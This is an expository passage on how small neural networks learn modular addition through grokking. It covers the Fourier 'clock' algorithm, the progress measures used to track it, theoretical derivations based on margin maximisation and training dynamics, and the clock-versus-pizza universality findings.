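Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, for example, *p* is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This task is much simpler than Othello, and researchers have recovered most of a network's calculation from its weights.

### Memorising first, generalising much later

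In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations like this one. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but improved very little on the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. They named this late improvement grokking.

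Memorisation was the natural outcome to expect, because the network had about 400,000 weights, not counting its token vectors, and fewer than 5,000 examples to fit. Once it had fitted them, the loss did almost nothing to change the weights further. Beren Millidge wrote in *Grokking Grokking* (2022) that standard statistical theory would predict endless overfitting, and suggested that the network finds the general solution by chance. In a network with many more weights than it needs, the settings with zero training loss form a large connected region. Training on small random batches adds noise, which moves the network around this region until it reaches a part that generalises. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would shorten the search by keeping it among settings with small weights.

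Millidge called these ideas speculative intuitions, but they can be tested. If the network wanders at random, we have no reason to expect steady progress towards the general solution while performance on unseen examples stays flat.

### Adding angles

Neel Nanda published the algorithm in August 2022 in the post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their main network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it started to get nearly all the others right.

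The network adds numbers by adding angles. If *p* = 7, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 lie around a circle, each a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) from the last. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. A full turn leads back to the same point, so adding the angles gives the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

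The network's embedding, the table of vectors it assigns to the numbers, stores each number *a* as the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*. When *k* is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and when *k* is 2, each step covers two-sevenths of a turn. The attention layer and the neurons then combine the angles *u* and *v* of the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

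cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*

sin(*u* + *v*) = sin *u* cos *v* + cos *u* sin *v*

Finally, the output weights compare this combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*. The cosine of the difference is 1 if the angles match and less if they don't. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so apart from a weight on each frequency,

score(*c*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

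Researchers later called this the "clock" algorithm, to distinguish it from a variant called the "pizza".

### Why several frequencies help

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2.

| Frequency | *c* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
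| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.62 because they are next to the right answer, 2, on the circle. Other frequencies put different numbers next to 2, so each wrong answer scores high on one circle and low on the others. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. Including the other frequencies therefore raises the *margin*, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one, from 0.38 to 3.5.

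The wrong answers all total exactly −0.5. For each one, the seven angles for *k* = 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The cosine for *k* = 0 is 1, and the cosines for *k* = 4, 5 and 6 repeat the values for 3, 2 and 1, so 1 plus twice the total is zero.

The effect is much larger modulo 113. With one frequency, the margin is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Nanda's main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59, giving a margin of about 2.4.

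A network doesn't have to choose its frequencies carefully. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if *m* frequencies are drawn at random, the margin exceeds δ*m* with probability at least ρ whenever

*m* > [2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For *p* = 113, four random frequencies therefore have at least a 50% chance of giving a margin above 0.4. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with *p*, and the number that trained networks used also grew roughly logarithmically.

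### Checking the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the weights were periodic. They then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, to the network's embedding. With 113 numbers, there are 56 possible frequencies, and weights without periodic structure would spread over all of them. The embedding had sizeable components at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

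*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) repeated this check modulo 97, with one training run per design. In a transformer, five frequencies, including zero (the constant part), accounted for 98.5% of the embedding's energy (its total squared size). In two networks without attention, the figure was only about 75%.

Periodic weights suggest the algorithm but don't show that the network carries it out. Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores. These weights consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The activations along these directions closely matched the sines and cosines of the combined angle, which explained 93% to 98% of their variance.

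For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only sines and cosines at one frequency, and products of two of these, explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. Each group of neurons that shared a frequency affected the scores only through that frequency.

The team then replaced or removed parts of the calculation and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
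| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the terms for *a* + *b* in the neurons | 5.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered it, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

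This is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be, because the algorithm specifies the few components the network needs and implies that the rest are unnecessary. Editing the scores also can't disrupt later layers, because the scores are the network's final output.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they used two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, so it measures how well the unfinished circle algorithm works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network performs without the algorithm. A network that has only memorised the training examples should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss.

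| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network built the circle algorithm while its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. The rise in excluded loss shows that it had also begun to use the algorithm for the training pairs, which it had already memorised. What remained of the memorised solution kept performance on unseen pairs poor until cleanup, when the network removed that solution and performance suddenly improved.

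Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup, as expected if the network were replacing a solution that needs large weights with one that needs smaller ones. Less weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and their networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions).

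Nanda's 2022 post also suggests why the amount of data matters. Memorising more examples takes more weight, whereas the circle algorithm needs the same amount however many examples there are. Above some number of examples, the algorithm needs less weight than memorising does. Nanda expects grokking just above that number, where switching to the algorithm saves only a little weight. With much more data, the networks improved on training and unseen pairs together.

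### What became of the chance discovery

These findings refute the random-walk account for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied. Progress towards the general solution was steady and began thousands of epochs before the jump. The team also trained on the full training set at each step, so no random batches supplied the noise that drives Millidge's random walk.

One weakness of both measures is that they require the key frequencies, which the researchers learned from the finished network. As the team acknowledged, this means the measures can't predict when a new network will grok. Working backward from the finished network can also make its path look more direct than it was. But the fall in the sum of squared weights supports the same conclusion, and it can be measured without knowing the frequencies.

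Chance may still matter at the very start of training. A commenter on the 2022 post asked how the random-walk account differed from Nanda's preferred idea, that training strengthens a rough version of the algorithm present by chance in the initial weights. Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart, because a network could also reach the rough version by chance within the first 200 steps. Eric Michaud had found some evidence that the structure is present before training. When Michaud projected the untrained embedding onto the directions in which the trained embedding forms a circle, it was already roughly circular.

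Later theory supports the idea that training keeps moving the network in a particular direction after memorisation. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed training with a small amount of weight decay, λ. The network quickly fits the data, and after a time of order 1/λ its weights begin to shrink while the loss stays low, so halving λ should roughly double the wait. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, similarly proved that training after memorisation minimises the size of the weights among zero-loss solutions, in the limit where the learning rate and weight decay are both tiny.

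The delay isn't unique to circles either. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained it by plotting loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss curve is typically shaped like an L and the test loss curve like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data perfectly but do badly on new data until its weights shrink. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic-like tasks. This explains why generalisation can come late, but not which algorithm the network learns in the meantime.

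Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the division run that made grokking famous didn't use any. Power and colleagues trained that network on small random batches, and they found elsewhere that noise in training helped networks generalise. Nanda's result doesn't cover such a run, so noise could still explain the grokking there.

Millidge revised that account in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), admitting that the original post had not explained why a random walk should end up at solutions that generalise and stay there. The addendum proposes that noise pushes a network towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and that these regions generalise better and take up more space. This gives the walk a direction, but the explanation still depends on noise.

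### Whether anyone expected the Fourier algorithm

Apparently no one had published a prediction, before Nanda's finding, that an ordinary network would learn to add by combining waves at several frequencies. Nanda's post mentions a friend who had independently come up with the algorithm while exploring grokking but had not published it.

Parts of the idea had already been published. Power and colleagues had plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and seen the numbers arranged in a circle, but they did not work out how the network used the circle. In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* used circles and rotations for arithmetic modulo 10, representing each number as a point in the plane and each operation, such as +3, as a matrix that moves the points. One can set this up by hand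 by placing 4 at 144° and making +3 a rotation by 108°, which moves 4 to 252°, the position of 7.

Paccanaro and Hinton's system learned an equivalent solution from 70 of the 90 possible examples and then completed all 90 correctly. It represented +1 as a rotation by about −108° instead of 36°, which corresponds to a circle with frequency 3, running backwards. But Paccanaro and Hinton had built in matrix multiplication, which includes rotation. Nanda's transformer had no such operation for adding numbers and constructed the products from attention and neurons. It also combined several frequencies, while the earlier system used one.

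The mechanistic finding therefore did not test any prediction about which algorithm the network would learn. It also did not explain why training produces this algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even if sines and cosines can solve the task, training will not necessarily find that solution. Researchers began to derive the algorithm from the training process only after they had seen it in the weights.

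### How complete the explanation is

Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but they did not fully explain how the network multiplies cosines and sines, as the trigonometric identities require. Its neurons are *ReLUs*, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The team had shown only that the products appear in the neurons' activations.

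A neuron that squares its input can create the kind of product the network needs. If the input is cos *u* + cos *v*, its square contains 2 cos *u* cos *v*, along with unwanted squares of each cosine. A ReLU, which bends at zero, also creates products. In Nanda's approximation, ReLU(0.5 + cos *u* + cos *v*) includes the term 0.43 cos *u* cos *v*.

Many neurons together can cancel most of the unwanted terms. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input and output weights followed waves of the same frequency. If the input wave was shifted by an angle φ, the output wave was shifted by 2φ, and the shifts within each frequency were spread evenly around the circle. For neurons that square their input, averaging over all shifts leaves, at each frequency,

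½ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) + ¼ cos(2π*k*(2*a* − *c*)/*p*) + ¼ cos(2π*k*(2*b* − *c*)/*p*)

When the network adds up the frequencies, the highest peak is at *a* + *b*, with peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. The calculation is therefore imperfect but still gives the right answer.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test for explanations of ReLU neurons. They argued that earlier work had treated the ReLU layer as a black box, because checking what it did meant running every possible input. They said a real explanation should let someone guarantee the layer's behaviour from its weights in far less time.

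They studied transformers with constant attention that added modulo 59, and found the same doubling of shifts. They interpreted each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve, so that the sum over neurons approximates an area:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is 2π*k*/*p* and φ ranges over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score that the circle algorithm requires at that frequency.

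In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum differed from the true area by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The upper bounds on the error that they could prove from the weights were between 48% and 70%. Any bound below 100% means the explanation captures something real, but these bounds were more than ten times the actual errors. They said they did not completely understand how the rectangles' errors cancel.

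They trained 150 more networks from different random seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. For 82% of the frequencies across those networks, the actual errors were all below 10%. The explanation therefore fits many networks of this type, but not all. It also does not directly fill the gap in the account of Nanda's network, where attention varied with the input and did some of the multiplying.

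McCracken and colleagues extended the replacement test to deeper networks. In attention-free networks of up to four layers, they could replace every neuron with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy. Transformers needed additional terms after the first layer. The researchers still could not say how many neurons each frequency requires.

A few details of Nanda's original network also remain unexplained. Its embedding includes a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use, and one group of neurons is always active. The network also went through another small, sudden change around epoch 43,000, long after it had grokked.

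## Deriving the modular addition algorithm from the training process

Once researchers had found the algorithm in the weights, theorists asked whether they could derive it from the loss, the architecture and how gradient descent updates weights. Such a derivation can explain why training produces the algorithm. It is weaker evidence than a forecast, but it is more convincing if it also yields untested predictions.

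### A solution written by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights that solve the task. The network has no attention and only one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. A neuron with frequency *k* assigns the first number, *a*, the weight cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ<sub>1</sub>) and the second, *b*, the weight cos(2π*kb*/*p* + φ<sub>2</sub>). It adds the two weights and squares the sum. For each candidate answer *c*, the squared sum is then multiplied by cos(2π*kc*/*p* + φ<sub>3</sub>) and passed to that answer's output.

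Multiplying this out gives a mixture of waves, one of which is

½ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p* + φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> − φ<sub>3</sub>)

If φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> = φ<sub>3</sub>, this wave peaks at the right answer whatever the neuron's frequency, so the peaks from all the neurons add up. The other waves have phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they mostly cancel when there are many neurons. The doubled shifts described in the previous section are the case where φ<sub>1</sub> = φ<sub>2</sub>.

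Gromov also trained such networks, some with plain gradient descent and some with AdamW, a popular variant. In both cases the values of φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> − φ<sub>3</sub> clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW. The trained networks were more accurate than handwritten ones with random phases, because training can tune the phases to cancel better. *Assign and Add* (2026) reported a neuron that matched Gromov's formula almost perfectly, in a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task.

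Unlike Nanda's networks, Gromov's grokked without any regularisation. They used squared-error loss, which measures the squared difference between the outputs and fixed targets.

The formula shows that a solution made of waves exists, and the experiments show that training gets close to it. Neither explains why training leads to this solution rather than to other weights that add correctly.

### The largest margin for a given size of weights

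Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proposed that training favours waves because they give the largest margin. Here a network's margin means its smallest margin on any example. Once a network gets every example right, it can keep lowering the usual cross-entropy loss by making its weights larger, which widens all the gaps between right and wrong answers. Regularisation limits this growth by adding a penalty, so that training minimises

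average loss + λ‖θ‖<sup>*r*</sup>

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their overall size, and λ and *r* are positive constants. Colin Wei and colleagues had proved that as λ approaches zero, the margin of the best solution, relative to its size, approaches the largest possible value.

Doubling all the weights in Gromov's network multiplies its outputs by eight, because the network squares weighted sums of its inputs and then multiplies the results by a second layer of weights. If one solution has a margin of 0.2 when its weights have size 1, and another has a margin of 0.025, the first needs weights of size 5 to reach a margin of 25 (5³ × 0.2 = 25), while the second needs weights of size 10. The first therefore reaches the same margin with a smaller penalty on its weights.

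Morwani and colleagues therefore looked for the network with the largest margin among all networks of the form

*f*(*a*, *b*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*u*<sub>*i*</sub>[*a*] + *v*<sub>*i*</sub>[*b*])² **w**<sub>*i*</sub>

Each neuron *i* in this network has a list of weights for each of the two inputs, **u**<sub>*i*</sub> and **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, and a third for the answers, **w**<sub>*i*</sub>. The theory assumes that the network trains on all *p*² input pairs, so it concerns which solution training reaches and does not explain why a network generalises to unseen pairs.

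### How the proof works

Proving that no other network has a larger margin is difficult, because the margin depends on the worst example. Morwani and colleagues got around this by finding what they call a *certificate pair*, which consists of a network θ\* and a way of weighting the examples. Under that weighting, θ\* must have the largest average margin of any network of its size. Its average margin must also equal its smallest margin. If both conditions hold, then for any rival θ,

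smallest margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ\* = smallest margin of θ\*

so no rival can do better.

Every pair of numbers plays the same role in modular addition, so the researchers gave all pairs equal weight. They also compared the right answer's score with the average score of the wrong answers instead of the highest. This turns the average margin into a sum of separate contributions from each neuron, so they could start by finding the best single neuron.

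A neuron's contribution turns out to be proportional to

Σ<sub>*j*≠0</sub> *û*(*j*) *v̂*(*j*) *ŵ*(−*j*)

where *û*(*j*), *v̂*(*j*) and *ŵ*(−*j*) measure how much of frequency *j* each list of weights contains. The size limit applies to the sum of their squares, which favours concentration. Suppose a neuron that puts everything into one frequency makes a contribution of 1. If it splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each of the three strengths falls to 1/√2 of its former value. Each product is then about 0.35, and the total is only 0.71. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency, and the same calculation produces Gromov's condition on the phases.

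To combine these neurons into a network, the researchers chose an unusual measure of size, the *L*<sub>2,3</sub> norm:

‖θ‖<sub>2,3</sub> = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ω<sub>*i*</sub>‖³)<sup>1/3</sup>

where ‖ω<sub>*i*</sub>‖ is the ordinary length of all the weights of neuron *i*. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its share of this sum by eight, so the network can divide its budget among equally good neurons in any proportion. Ordinary weight decay uses squares instead of cubes, so doubling the weights would cost only four times as much. The largest average margin would then come from putting everything into one neuron, which cannot add correctly because its highest-scoring answer is always the same. The certificate would fail, so the researchers chose the norm to suit the proof.

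The last step is to justify using the average wrong answer in place of the best one. This is valid if all the wrong answers tie, as they did in the example of 5 + 4 modulo 7. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network of 4(*p* − 1) neurons that achieves such a tie for every pair of inputs. They proved that for any network at least this wide, the largest margin at size 1 is

γ\* = √(2/27) / (√*p* (*p* − 1))

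and that any network that reaches it has only single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2.

### A rival without waves

Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that adds correctly without using waves. If no such network could exist, the theorem would explain little about training. For each pair (*a*, *b*), the constructed network has two neurons that raise the score of the right answer when it receives that pair and cancel each other out otherwise. It has therefore memorised the whole addition table. Its weights contain all the frequencies equally, so no neuron specialises in a single frequency.

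With its weights scaled as favourably as possible, the memorising network has a margin of about 0.385/*p*² at size 1. For *p* = 71, that is 7.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The best network made of waves has a margin of 4.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, about six times larger, so margin maximisation favours waves.

The researchers then trained two networks with 500 neurons to add modulo 71. One matched the theorem's assumptions, with squared activations and the *L*<sub>2,3</sub> penalty. The other used ReLU neurons and an ordinary *L*<sub>2</sub> penalty, which is closer to normal practice.

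| Implied by the theorem | Squared neurons, *L*<sub>2,3</sub> penalty | ReLU neurons, ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron uses one frequency | Almost exactly 100% of the power of its input weights | Mostly around 90% |
| All 35 frequencies appear | Yes, in roughly equal numbers of neurons | Yes, in roughly equal numbers of neurons |
| The margin approaches γ\* | Yes | The theorem gives no value |

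The first network confirms all three consequences of the theorem. The second suggests that the general pattern does not depend on the unusual norm and activation. But both networks were too narrow for the memorising solution, which needs 2*p*² neurons, or 10,082 for *p* = 71. A network with at least that many neurons would be a better test, because training could then produce either solution and the theorem would still apply, as it holds for any width above 280.

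He and colleagues provide further evidence that squared neurons are a reasonable simplification. They replaced the activation function in their trained ReLU network for addition modulo 23 without retraining it. Accuracy remained at 100% with *x*², *x*⁴ or |*x*|, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with *x* or *x*³. A ReLU is half the sum of *x* and |*x*|. When the phases are evenly spread, the *x* parts cancel across neurons, leaving the |*x*| parts, which treat positive and negative inputs alike, as *x*² does.

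A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the best solution but does not show that gradient descent will find it. Gromov's experiments also fall outside the theory because they use squared-error loss, which rises when outputs exceed their targets and so does not push the network to keep increasing its margin. To explain why waves appear in those experiments too, a theory has to describe how the weights change during training.

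### Predicting the order of the frequencies

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analysed two-layer networks trained from very small initial weights with squared-error loss. The loss in such networks often stays flat for long stretches between sudden drops. They explain this pattern by dividing the neurons into *dormant* ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and *active* ones, which noticeably affect the output.

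While the loss is flat, each dormant neuron develops independently. Its weights change direction much faster than they grow, so they turn towards the direction that would best correct the network's remaining errors. Kunin and colleagues measure how well a neuron matches those errors by its *utility*, the average over all inputs of the product of its output and the errors. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to become active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further, which produces the sudden drop. This changes the remaining errors, so the other dormant neurons turn towards a new target and the process repeats.

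For modular addition, the researchers represented each number by a shifted copy of a list of *p* numbers called the template, **x**. To represent 3, for example, they moved every entry three places along, wrapping entries from the end around to the beginning. The usual input to such a network, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, is a special case.

They proved that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights are waves at the template's strongest frequency, ξ. The highest utility is

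√(2/(27*p*³)) |*x̂*[ξ]|³

where *x̂*[ξ] is the template's coefficient at that frequency. Halving the coefficient therefore reduces the highest utility to an eighth, so weaker frequencies should take much longer to appear. Once the network has learned a frequency, that frequency drops out of the errors and the next strongest takes over.

Kunin and colleagues tested this with *p* = 20 and a template made of three waves, with coefficients of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. According to the theory, six neurons are enough to learn a frequency completely, so the network's 18 neurons were just enough for all three. The theory also gives the loss after each step as the sum of |*x̂*|²/*p* over the frequencies not yet learned.

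| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.56 |
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 |

The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its neurons formed groups that each used one frequency. A simulation of the alternating process, started from the same initial weights, closely matched actual training.

The utility formula has the same factor of √(2/27) as the formula for the largest margin. In both theories, a neuron's contribution depends on the product of three wave strengths, and the sum of their squares is limited. This similarity may explain why waves also appeared in Gromov's networks, even though they did not start with especially small weights.

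The prediction about order doesn't apply to most of the networks in this literature. Their inputs are ordinarily a single 1 among zeros, which gives all the frequencies equal coefficients, so the template cannot determine which frequency the network learns first. Kunin and colleagues also simplified their analysis by letting a whole group of neurons become active at once, and they have not proved in general that their process matches gradient descent. Their theory covers only two-layer networks.

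### How far these count as predictions

Both theories came after researchers had found the waves, and their assumptions reflect this. Morwani and colleagues chose a norm that made their proof work, and Kunin and colleagues chose inputs that gave the frequencies an order. Deriving waves under these assumptions is therefore not an independent test. The theories' other consequences are better evidence, because training could have stalled at a lower margin, left out some frequencies or learned the planted ones in a different order.

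Morwani and colleagues also applied their method to a task without modular arithmetic. The network received ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and was trained to determine whether the product of four of them was positive or negative. The theory implies that each neuron in use gives those four inputs weights of equal size and ignores the other six. A trained network showed this pattern and approached the predicted margin. This result makes it harder to argue that the researchers had tailored the method to one known answer.

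The clearest mismatch is in the number of frequencies. The theorem requires all of them, but the transformer that prompted this work used only 5 of 56. According to the scores in the previous section, five equally weighted frequencies modulo 113 give a margin of about 0.48 per frequency, compared with 1.01 when a network uses all 56. By the theorem's measure of size, the transformer's solution therefore achieves only about half of the available margin. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover transformers, but it means that margin maximisation in this form cannot fully explain Nanda's network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that added modulo 31 also relied on a small set of frequencies, and the number varied with how they were trained. The next section discusses why some networks use so few.

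Researchers can also test such theories by checking which tasks a network can learn. Gromov's formula extends to any function of the form *f*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*b*) modulo *p*, such as *a*² + *b*², because the network can apply *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> when it assigns waves to its inputs. But *a*³ + *ab*² + *b* is not of this form, and networks failed to generalise on it even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

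Gromov could not say in general which functions networks would generalise on. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the formula to multiplication and to sums with many terms, and proposed a rule for which modular polynomials two-layer networks can learn. Training a network on any new polynomial could show this rule to be wrong.

### Theories that predict more

When all the frequencies start with equal coefficients, something else must decide which one a neuron adopts. He and colleagues trace the choice to the neuron's random starting weights, which contain a little of every frequency. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and let *D* be the difference between its output phase and twice its input phase. For squared neurons with small starting weights, the strengths grow at approximately these rates:

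dα/d*t* ≈ 2*p*αβ cos *D*

dβ/d*t* ≈ *p*α² cos *D*

If two frequencies start equally strong, one with *D* = 10° grows nearly six times as fast as one with *D* = 80° (cos 10° is 0.98 and cos 80° is 0.17). Growth also speeds up as the strengths increase, so an early lead becomes decisive. The researchers proved that when all the frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably wins.

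In the neuron shown in detail, the winning frequency did start relatively strong and well aligned. A more demanding test would be to predict the winning frequency of every neuron in a new network from the starting weights, then train the network and count the correct predictions.

Two other papers extend the theory to *groups*, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Every group has *irreducible representations*, sets of matrices that combine in the same way as its operations and can't be split into simpler sets. For modular addition, these correspond to the waves. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely settles on one irreducible representation. When the order of the operations doesn't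 matter, as in addition, the neurons spread evenly over all the representations except the trivial one. This is the same prediction that conflicts with Nanda's transformer.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to compose a sequence of *k* operations. They proved that two-layer networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. To learn the task perfectly, such a network needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with *k*. Deeper networks can avoid this growth by combining neighbouring operations first, which takes about log *k* layers.

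Most of these derivations start by describing the weights as waves, which is an easy choice for someone who already knows the solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the waves from the training data. For a fixed first number *a*, the data match each second number *b* with the answer *a* + *b*, which shifts the list of numbers by *a* places. When the weights are small, these shifts determine the main part of the gradient. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so each frequency grows or shrinks independently.

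The theory also predicts that a neuron survives weight decay only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome it, and the others shrink towards zero. The researchers tested different amounts of decay on networks trained with 10% of the labels replaced by random ones.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted all the training labels, including the random ones, but got none of the unseen pairs right |
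| 0.0001 | Fitted nearly all the training labels and generalised |
| 0.0005 | Generalised and ignored the random labels |
| 0.001 | Did not converge |

As the theory predicts, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew came to concentrate on one frequency. The failure without weight decay contrasts with Gromov's results, but this network used cross-entropy loss and had some wrong labels to memorise.

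The researchers then used the same method to predict a frequency for XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers, and found that frequency in the trained networks. The calculation needs only the training data, so others can make predictions for new operations before they train a network.

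## Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm

The networks in the last two sections mostly added numbers with waves, even though their designs, losses and starting weights differed. This fits the *universality hypothesis*, a very general training-based prediction that networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks develop similar features and algorithms. If it is true, what researchers learn from analyzing one small network should apply to many others; otherwise, they may have to analyze each network from scratch.

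In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong from weak universality. Under *strong universality*, similarly trained networks contain the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of connected components that does one job. Under *weak universality*, the networks follow the same principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary way.

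### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 to see whether all networks add in the same way. One network had normal attention. In another, they held attention constant, so it could not help to multiply anything. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the first appeared to use the clock algorithm that Nanda had found, while the second used a different algorithm, called the pizza.

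A clock network adds the angles of the two numbers, whereas a pizza network averages their positions to find their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards the 3, and the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards the 9. Both pairs add up to 6 o'clock. Every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

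This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The sum of 1 and 7 is 8 and the sum of 2 and 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c* show the same weakness. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for frequency *k*, they are

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the two numbers are equal, 0.5 for 1 and 5 on the clock face, and 0 for opposite numbers. Using several frequencies helps because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

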